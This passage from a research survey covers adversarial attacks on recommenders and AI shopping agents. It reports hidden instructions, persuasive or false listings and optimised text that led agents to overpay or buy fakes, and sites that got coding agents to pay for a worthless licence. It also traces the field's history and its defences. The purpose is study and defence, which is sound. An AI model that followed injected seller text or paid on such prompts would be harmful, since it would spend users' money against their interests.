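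A second site tried to make coding agents pay for a worthless licence, and four of the 26 models paid in Zscaler's test. The attacker's account had received some money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports no payment matching the amount requested, so this attack has no confirmed victim despite good evidence of real attempts.

### Persuasive copy and false claims

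A seller can influence a shopping agent by rewriting a product description, without hiding anything. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop in which an AI agent chose one of eight products. They asked another AI to improve one product's description, using competitors' market shares as a guide but without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. They ran 200 trials before and after each change.

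The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the individual changes had no statistically significant effect, but one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points, the largest gain. Allouah and colleagues were in effect testing good copywriting, though the seller had tailored the text to a machine.

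Other tests used more aggressive sales language. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text in search results and on product pages led agents to choose products that cost two to three times as much, although the agents' instructions hadn't changed. In one example, an agent bought a $49.99 shirt when the cheapest option was $13.71. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes measuring the influence of a seller's cue by the price difference that cancels it out.

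False claims in a product listing can mislead a language model even without clever wording. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes one author's test of nine current models. The fake listing combined a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews with a price about a quarter of competing listings' prices or less. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 22%. Models wrote that a deal looked suspicious in 315 cases but still bought the fake in 137 of them.

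*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market for AI agents, compares several tactics: fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors' food, and hidden instructions. The first three could also deceive a human customer, so ordinary rules against false advertising seem to fit them. Hidden instructions and GCG's gibberish are aimed only at the machine, so they are closer to the panda attack.

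TextFooler's titles are harder to classify. They may contain no false claim and no instruction, but the attacker chose each word by watching how the model responded. The size of the effect is a partial guide. On RecFormer, GPT-3.5's marketing copy increased the number of users reached by 4% to 27%, depending on the type of product, while the calculated attacks increased it by 183% to 520%. But the phone cover's gain shows that honest copy can occasionally have a large effect too.

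### Why "imperceptible" has no agreed meaning for text

Researchers can limit how much each pixel in an image changes and check that people still see the same picture. Text has no comparable unit of change. Deleting "not" from "not waterproof" reverses the meaning, while rewriting an entire sentence may leave its meaning unchanged.

Researchers use different tests of whether altered text would go unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues count changed words and measure perplexity and similarity of meaning. Oh and colleagues asked people which text looked realistic. *StealthRank* (2025) aims for fluent text without obvious trigger words. Nestaas and colleagues require only that visitors can't see the text on the page. Their hidden instructions would fail most tests of fluency, although a well-written false description would pass.

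Perplexity is an especially unreliable measure of how natural a product title is, because titles are often strings of keywords. On sports products, the titles altered by TextFooler had a lower perplexity than the originals (2,071 versus 2,159), which would make them more natural by this measure.

The result also depends on how much text goes into the calculation. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) measures the perplexity of the inserted text and the original description together. A very odd 30-word insertion might have a perplexity of 1,000, and the 270-word description around it a perplexity of 20. Because perplexity averages on a logarithmic scale, the combined figure would be only about 30, even though a customer would still notice the odd sentence.

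### Defences and what they cost

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to correct spelling, grammar and suspicious word choices in the altered titles. These are the results for beauty products on RecFormer, where the original titles had reached 0.46% of users:

| Attack | Users reached, no defence | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors (DeepWordBug) | 2.13% | 0.59% |
| Added punctuation (PuncAttack) | 1.65% | 0.60% |
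| Similar words (TextFooler) | 2.84% | 2.01% |
| Similar words (BertAttack) | 2.71% | 2.04% |

Correction removed most of the effect of typing errors and punctuation, but much less of the effect of word substitution, because a well-chosen synonym isn't a mistake. The defence reduced nDCG by at most 1.5% in these tests, but the researchers seem to have corrected only the altered titles. A shop wouldn't know which those were, so it would have to pay for an LLM to process every title and risk changing unaltered ones.

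*SCI-Defense* (2026) instead looks for manipulation before the LLM ranks the products, and allows one extra LLM call per candidate, or up to ten for a search with ten products. It aims to leave honest sellers alone and to link every intervention to a particular listing and reason, so that the seller can appeal. Nestaas and colleagues had also argued that defences may need to trace an LLM's choice back to individual pieces of text.

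Defences against prompt injection in other applications include paraphrasing the input and rejecting text with high perplexity. According to *GuardAgent* (2026), systematic tests have found that existing defences either offer limited protection or make the system significantly less useful, and none was designed for recommenders. *GuardAgent* proposes a detector that keeps updating its rules as attacks change. Blocking hidden instructions would not prevent all manipulation, because Nestaas and colleagues also found that wildly exaggerated claims alone could make an LLM choose a particular plugin.

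## How far recommendation lagged behind vision and language, and why

The first adversarial images appeared in 2013, and the first study of adversarial perturbations in a recommender followed five years later, in 2018. Language researchers took only three years. Language is a useful comparison because words are discrete, like user and item IDs.

### How language researchers adapted the idea

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, April 2016) attacked a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The network turns each word into an embedding of 128 numbers. The attack computes how the output changes with each of those numbers, which gives the direction in which to move a word's embedding. Usually no word has exactly the desired embedding, so the attack searches a 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose embedding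 lies most nearly in that direction from the original. It keeps replacing words until the label changes.

As an invented example, suppose each word has two numbers, and the "positive" score rises with the first and falls with the second. The program could lower the score by replacing "superb" (0.8, 0.1) with "wooden" (0.2, 0.5), which has a lower first number and a higher second number. Replacing "superb" with "table" (0.3, 0.4) would also lower the score.

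Changing an average of 9 words in a 71-word review made the network misclassify it every time. But the network was trained on these reviews and had classified them all correctly. On new reviews, it was right only 78% of the time even without an attack. The method also doesn't ensure that the review keeps its meaning, so if "superb" becomes "wooden", the new label may be correct.

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoided that problem by leaving the original text unchanged. Jia and Liang tested systems that answer questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by adding one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. One question was which ABC division handles domestic television distribution. Their program changed some of the question's words and invented an answer to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."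 Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer.

Across 16 published systems, the average score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 75.4 to 36.4 out of 100. People who saw one randomly chosen sentence of this kind lost only 3.4 points.

Jia and Liang added a visible sentence and required only that the correct answer stay correct. They described the weakness as the opposite of the one in vision. An image classifier treats pictures with the same meaning as different, while the question-answering systems treated sentences with different meanings as the same.

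### The dates compared

The first surveys and software libraries in each field also help date the spread of adversarial examples. Akhtar and Mian presented *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* as the first comprehensive survey for vision. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) made a similar claim for language in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, and Deldjoo and colleagues made one for recommendation.

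Attack libraries let researchers test defences against the same attacks. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) explains that a model may do well in a test because it is robust or merely because the attack was badly programmed. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) released *TextAttack*, a library with 16 attacks on language models. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) released *RecAD*, a library of attacks on recommenders, and complained that the field still had no widely recognised benchmark.

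| | Vision | Language | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adversarial example | 2013, Szegedy and colleagues | April 2016, Papernot and colleagues | July 2018, He and colleagues |
| First survey | January 2018, Akhtar and Mian | January 2019, Zhang and colleagues | May 2020, Deldjoo and colleagues |
| Software library | October 2016, CleverHans | May 2020, TextAttack | September 2023, RecAD |

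By calendar year, recommendation was five years behind vision in first adversarial examples, two in surveys and seven in libraries. The two-year gap in surveys is weak evidence that recommendation was catching up, because vision's first survey came five years after its first paper, whereas recommendation's came after two.

Several of these "firsts" are disputable. Zhang and colleagues credit Jia and Liang with the first attack on a neural network for text, although Papernot's came 15 months earlier. Dalvi and colleagues altered the words of spam emails in 2004, before anyone attacked an image network, but the filter they attacked wasn't a neural network. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) already lists textfool, a program that fools text classifiers by swapping in synonyms, and AdversariaLib, a library for testing classifiers in general.

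Recommendation also had an older library, SDLib. According to Wang and colleagues, its attacks were out of date and it couldn't run a whole experiment, from making fake profiles to retraining the recommender. RecAD can, but it isn't a close equivalent of CleverHans because it deals with fake profiles, while CleverHans alters the inputs of trained models.

### What recommender researchers borrowed

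The next table traces the main recommender studies back to their sources. One of them, FNCF (Du and colleagues, 2019), has not come up before. It protects a neural recommender with distillation, a defence in which one network learns from another's outputs.

| Study | Vision result it draws on | Algorithm it borrows | What it perturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | None | Poisoning of support vector machines | Fake users' ratings |
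| He and colleagues (APR), 2018 | The panda | Fast gradient method, adversarial training | User and item embeddings |
| Tang, Du and colleagues (AMR), 2018 | The panda | Fast gradient method, adversarial training | Features of product photos |
| Christakopoulou and Banerjee, 2019 | GANs, not adversarial examples | GAN | Fake users' profiles |
| Du and colleagues (FNCF), 2019 | The Carlini–Wagner attack | Carlini–Wagner attack, distillation | User and item embeddings |
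| Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2020 | Repeated-step attacks | Iterative FGSM | User and item embeddings |
| Di Noia and colleagues (TAaMR), 2020 | The panda, repeated-step attacks | FGSM and its iterative form | Product photos |
| Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020 | Hardened image networks | FGSM, its iterative form, Carlini–Wagner attack | Product photos |
| Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020 | The panda, the printed photographs | None from vision | Fake users' profiles |
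| Cohen and colleagues, 2021 | Black-box attacks on classifiers | Slopes estimated from the model's outputs | Product photos |
| Jinghao Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | None, but attacks on text classifiers | TextFooler | Product titles |

Recommender researchers often borrowed methods that vision researchers had already improved on or defeated. APR used a single-step attack two years after Kurakin and colleagues had published the iterative form. FNCF uses distillation against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was designed to test distillation as a defence for image classifiers. Akhtar and Mian reported in January 2018 that the defence had failed almost completely. But Deldjoo and colleagues report that FNCF made the recommender more robust. FNCF also adds adversarial noise during training, which may explain the different result.

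By a rough count, the same survey lists 17 papers on attacks and defences that concern the accuracy of recommendations: one from 2018, eight from 2019 and eight from the part of 2020 it covers. Thirteen of them use FGSM. Eleven perturb embeddings, four perturb photos or their features, and two create fake users.

The count depends on how Deldjoo and colleagues searched. They looked for "adversarial recommend" in three databases, one of which matched only titles, and favoured leading conferences and journals. This search could easily miss a paper with "shilling" or "poisoning" in its title. They describe the 2016 attack by Li and colleagues as a milestone, yet it isn't among the 17.

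*Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists the attacks that the search missed. One from 2017 creates false records of people viewing two items together, and one from 2018 targets recommenders that represent users and items as a network. If these attacks were included, the series would begin with one paper in 2016, one in 2017 and two in 2018.

### Early in one kind of attack, late in another

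Whether recommendation lagged depends on the kind of attack. O'Mahony and colleagues were adding fake users to a recommender's training data in 2002, 15 years before Gu and colleagues put tampered stop signs into an image network's training data. The calculated fake profiles of 2016 also preceded the stop signs, by one year.

Ideas about attacks also spread from recommendation to researchers outside it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a general survey from October 2018, has a section on poisoning collaborative filtering, based on the attack by Li and colleagues.

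The five-year lag therefore applies to small calculated perturbations of a trained model, the kind of attack that began with Szegedy and colleagues. Matrix factorisation was already well established when BPR appeared in 2009, and BPR's loss has a gradient, so everything needed for APR was available once Goodfellow and colleagues published FGSM in 2014.

### Discrete inputs and missing inputs

He and colleagues explained that they couldn't copy the image attacks directly because a recommender's inputs are discrete. But text is discrete too, and Zhang and colleagues list this as the first of three obstacles for language researchers. The other two are that readers notice a changed word and that a changed word can change the meaning. Language researchers had found ways around these obstacles by 2016 and 2017.

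One way to handle discrete inputs is to perturb their embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did with words in 2016. APR does much the same with users and items, so discreteness can't explain why recommender researchers took another two years.

A recommender's input can be perturbed even when it is discrete. AdvIR, a recommender that Park and colleagues published in 2019, adds perturbations directly to the input, which can be a one-hot vector with one position per user. Adding 0.01 at Ben's position in Ana's vector adds a hundredth of Ben's embedding to hers. No real user has the resulting embedding, but the model can still train on it.

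A more serious difference is that Papernot's attacker could rewrite a review and submit it to the classifier, while an attacker of a pure collaborative filtering system has nothing to alter at test time.

Some recommenders are more like text models because they predict a person's next choice from a sequence of earlier ones. Replacing one item in that sequence would be like replacing a word in a review, but the attacker would have to alter a real user's history. Wang and colleagues point out that platforms tie accounts to email addresses and phones, and they consider such attacks easy to detect and unsuited to large-scale use. This helps explain why outsiders kept attacking the training data and why He and colleagues turned to the model's parameters.

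The lack of an agreed definition of an imperceptible change is a weaker explanation for the lag. Deldjoo and colleagues list it as an open problem for recommenders. But Jia and Liang replaced the requirement that changes be imperceptible with one that suited their task, and Xiangnan He and colleagues did without it by comparing their perturbation with random noise of the same size. For fake profiles, the natural requirement is that the account resemble a real customer's, and researchers had used that requirement since the early 2000s.

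### Late deep learning, and a test case

Akhtar and Mian date vision researchers' enthusiasm for deep learning from 2012, when a deep network performed impressively in a large image-recognition contest. Recommender researchers adopted neural networks later, and in 2018 He and colleagues still described the neural models they compared against as recent. If adversarial examples were a problem only for deep networks, it would have made sense for recommender researchers to wait.

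Shallow models are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. FGSM had fooled a simple linear classifier, and APR targeted matrix factorisation, which scores items with an inner product. Recommendation's late adoption of deep learning may still have contributed to the lag by affecting what researchers read. Someone who worked on matrix factorisation in 2014 had little reason to follow papers on the flaws of deep image networks.

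VBPR is a good test of all four explanations because none of them applies to it. He and McAuley published this recommender in 2015, a year after the panda example. Its product photos are made of continuous pixels, sellers can upload new ones after training, customers can see whether a photo looks normal, and a deep network processes the photos. FGSM needed very little adaptation to work on VBPR, yet the first attack came only in 2018.

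Part of that three-year delay may be ordinary, since a new recommender takes time to become well known. But the delay makes up more than half of the total lag, and no technical obstacle explains it for this recommender. The technical obstacles better explain what recommender researchers perturbed than when they began.

### What the field was looking for

In their survey, Deldjoo and colleagues write that recommender research long pursued accuracy as its "golden objective". The history of GANs supports this. GANs and the panda attack both date from 2014, but recommender researchers took up GANs in 2017, with a system called IRGAN, and adversarial perturbations in 2018. The survey covers 53 papers that use GANs and only 21 on attacks and defences, including four on privacy and fairness.

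GANs didn't fit recommenders easily either. A GAN normally learns by adjusting its output slightly, but choosing an item is as discrete as choosing a word. Researchers had to estimate the gradient with reinforcement learning or replace the choice with a smooth approximation. Discreteness evidently didn't deter them when a method promised more accurate recommendations.

Adversarial training became popular for a similar reason. Twelve of the 17 papers use it, and He and colleagues had presented it as a way to make recommendations more accurate. But an interest in accuracy can't explain the whole delay, because vision researchers also cared a great deal about accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues had already reported in 2014 that adversarial training reduced errors on ordinary digits, so a recommender researcher who cared only about accuracy had a reason to try it then.

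The existing work on fake profiles could have delayed the borrowing by keeping security-minded researchers busy. The dates in Cheng and colleagues' list of 22 common or representative fake-profile attacks make this doubtful:

| Period | Attacks listed |
|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | 5 |
| 2008–2015 | 0 |
| 2016–2019 | 4 |
| 2020–2023 | 13 |

The list is selective, and researchers kept studying how to detect fake users, but work on new recommender attacks seems to have slowed during the years when vision researchers discovered adversarial examples and learned to compute them quickly. Recommender researchers interested in attacks probably had time to try something new.

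The older work on fake users may also have made adversarial examples seem less relevant to recommender researchers. They already used "robustness" to mean resistance to fake users, and they defended against fake users mostly by looking for suspicious accounts, so a paper about altered pixels would not have looked like an answer to their problem. This explanation fits the way He and colleagues set fake profiles aside as a separate subject, but the evidence for it is only circumstantial.

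### The people who carried the idea

Language had an advantage over recommendation because some researchers worked on both images and text. Goodfellow led the panda study and worked with Miyato on perturbed word embeddings. Papernot developed an attack on image classifiers before leading the attack on film reviews. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot maintained CleverHans together.

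None of APR's four researchers had worked on these studies. They knew the vision work from reading it, and two of them were interns at the National University of Singapore. The 2018 date is therefore partly a matter of chance. If another group had tried the experiment in 2016, the lag behind vision would have been three years, the same as for language.

Two groups did much of the work after 2018 and account for five of the 17 papers. The Singapore researchers followed APR with AMR. Xiangnan He, who led the APR study, later moved to the University of Science and Technology of China and helped write RecAD. A group at the Polytechnic University of Bari, in Italy, produced three of the eight papers the survey lists for 2020: the test of repeated steps, TAaMR and the study of hardened image networks.

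The Bari group also taught the subject. Deldjoo and colleagues gave a tutorial in February 2020 at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. A second tutorial, at the recommender conference RecSys later that year, included practical exercises on matrix factorisation trained with BPR. Their survey appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021.

These efforts can't have started the growth, because the number of papers had already risen from one to eight in 2019. They probably made it easier for newcomers to join. Apart from tutorials, the survey's online companion lists 20 papers on attacks and defences and links to code for nine of them. Sharing code seems to have become more common, since three of the ten papers from 2018 and 2019 have links, compared with six of the ten from 2020 and 2021. The maintainers promised regular updates, but the newest entries date from 2021.

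Language researchers' software was easier to reuse. TextAttack builds each attack from four parts: a goal, a set of constraints, a way to change the text and a search method. Someone trying to promote a product could in principle keep the last three and replace the goal "change the label" with "raise this product's score". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes a second library, OpenAttack, with 15 attacks and support for Chinese as well as English. When recommenders built on language models arrived, researchers already had attacks to try on them.

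### How much of the gap remained by 2026

For attacks on text, the delay had shrunk to about a year. Other researchers published GCG as an attack on chatbots in 2023, and Kumar and Lakkaraju used it to promote a coffee machine in 2024. TextFooler took longer to reach recommenders, but recommenders built on language models were still new when Jinghao Zhang and colleagues attacked them. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) says that language models can help defend recommenders but also create a new way to attack them through text.

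Methods for images have also been adopted in recommender research. *Beyond Covers and Titles* cites a 2024 attack that promotes products using diffusion, a technique for generating images. It also cites defences with mathematical guarantees against poisoned data, and a study of attacks that coordinate several kinds of content. Research on the physical world reached recommender papers years after the panda image did, and the same paper cites the study of 3D-printed objects from which Brown and colleagues took their method of averaging over many views.

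Recommendation was ahead in one respect. In 2018, He et al. trained a recommender against perturbed parameters because they couldn't perturb the input, as vision researchers did. General machine-learning research took up this kind of training later. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), which is about making fake profiles work on recommenders the attacker didn't plan for, cites a 2020 paper on training neural networks against perturbed weights.

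*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) still counts fake profiles, the older attack, among the most representative and practical threats. It also links them to the vision findings, arguing that if neural recommenders are sensitive to small perturbations, a few well-designed fake users could have a disproportionate effect. This is plausible but doesn't necessarily follow, because fake users change the model through training rather than perturbing the input to a trained model.

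Other gaps have closed slowly. In 2020, Deldjoo and colleagues asked how attacks affect goals other than accuracy, such as the diversity and fairness of recommendations. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) addresses part of that question.

The largest remaining difference is in how researchers test their claims. The 2020 survey also called for a common description of attackers' knowledge and abilities, so that results would be comparable. In 2023, Wang and colleagues still found studies using different datasets, settings and assumptions, often without public code. A year later, Cheng and colleagues released another library, ShillingREC, again to make comparisons fair. Vision researchers share a standard test, AutoAttack, and a public leaderboard, RobustBench.
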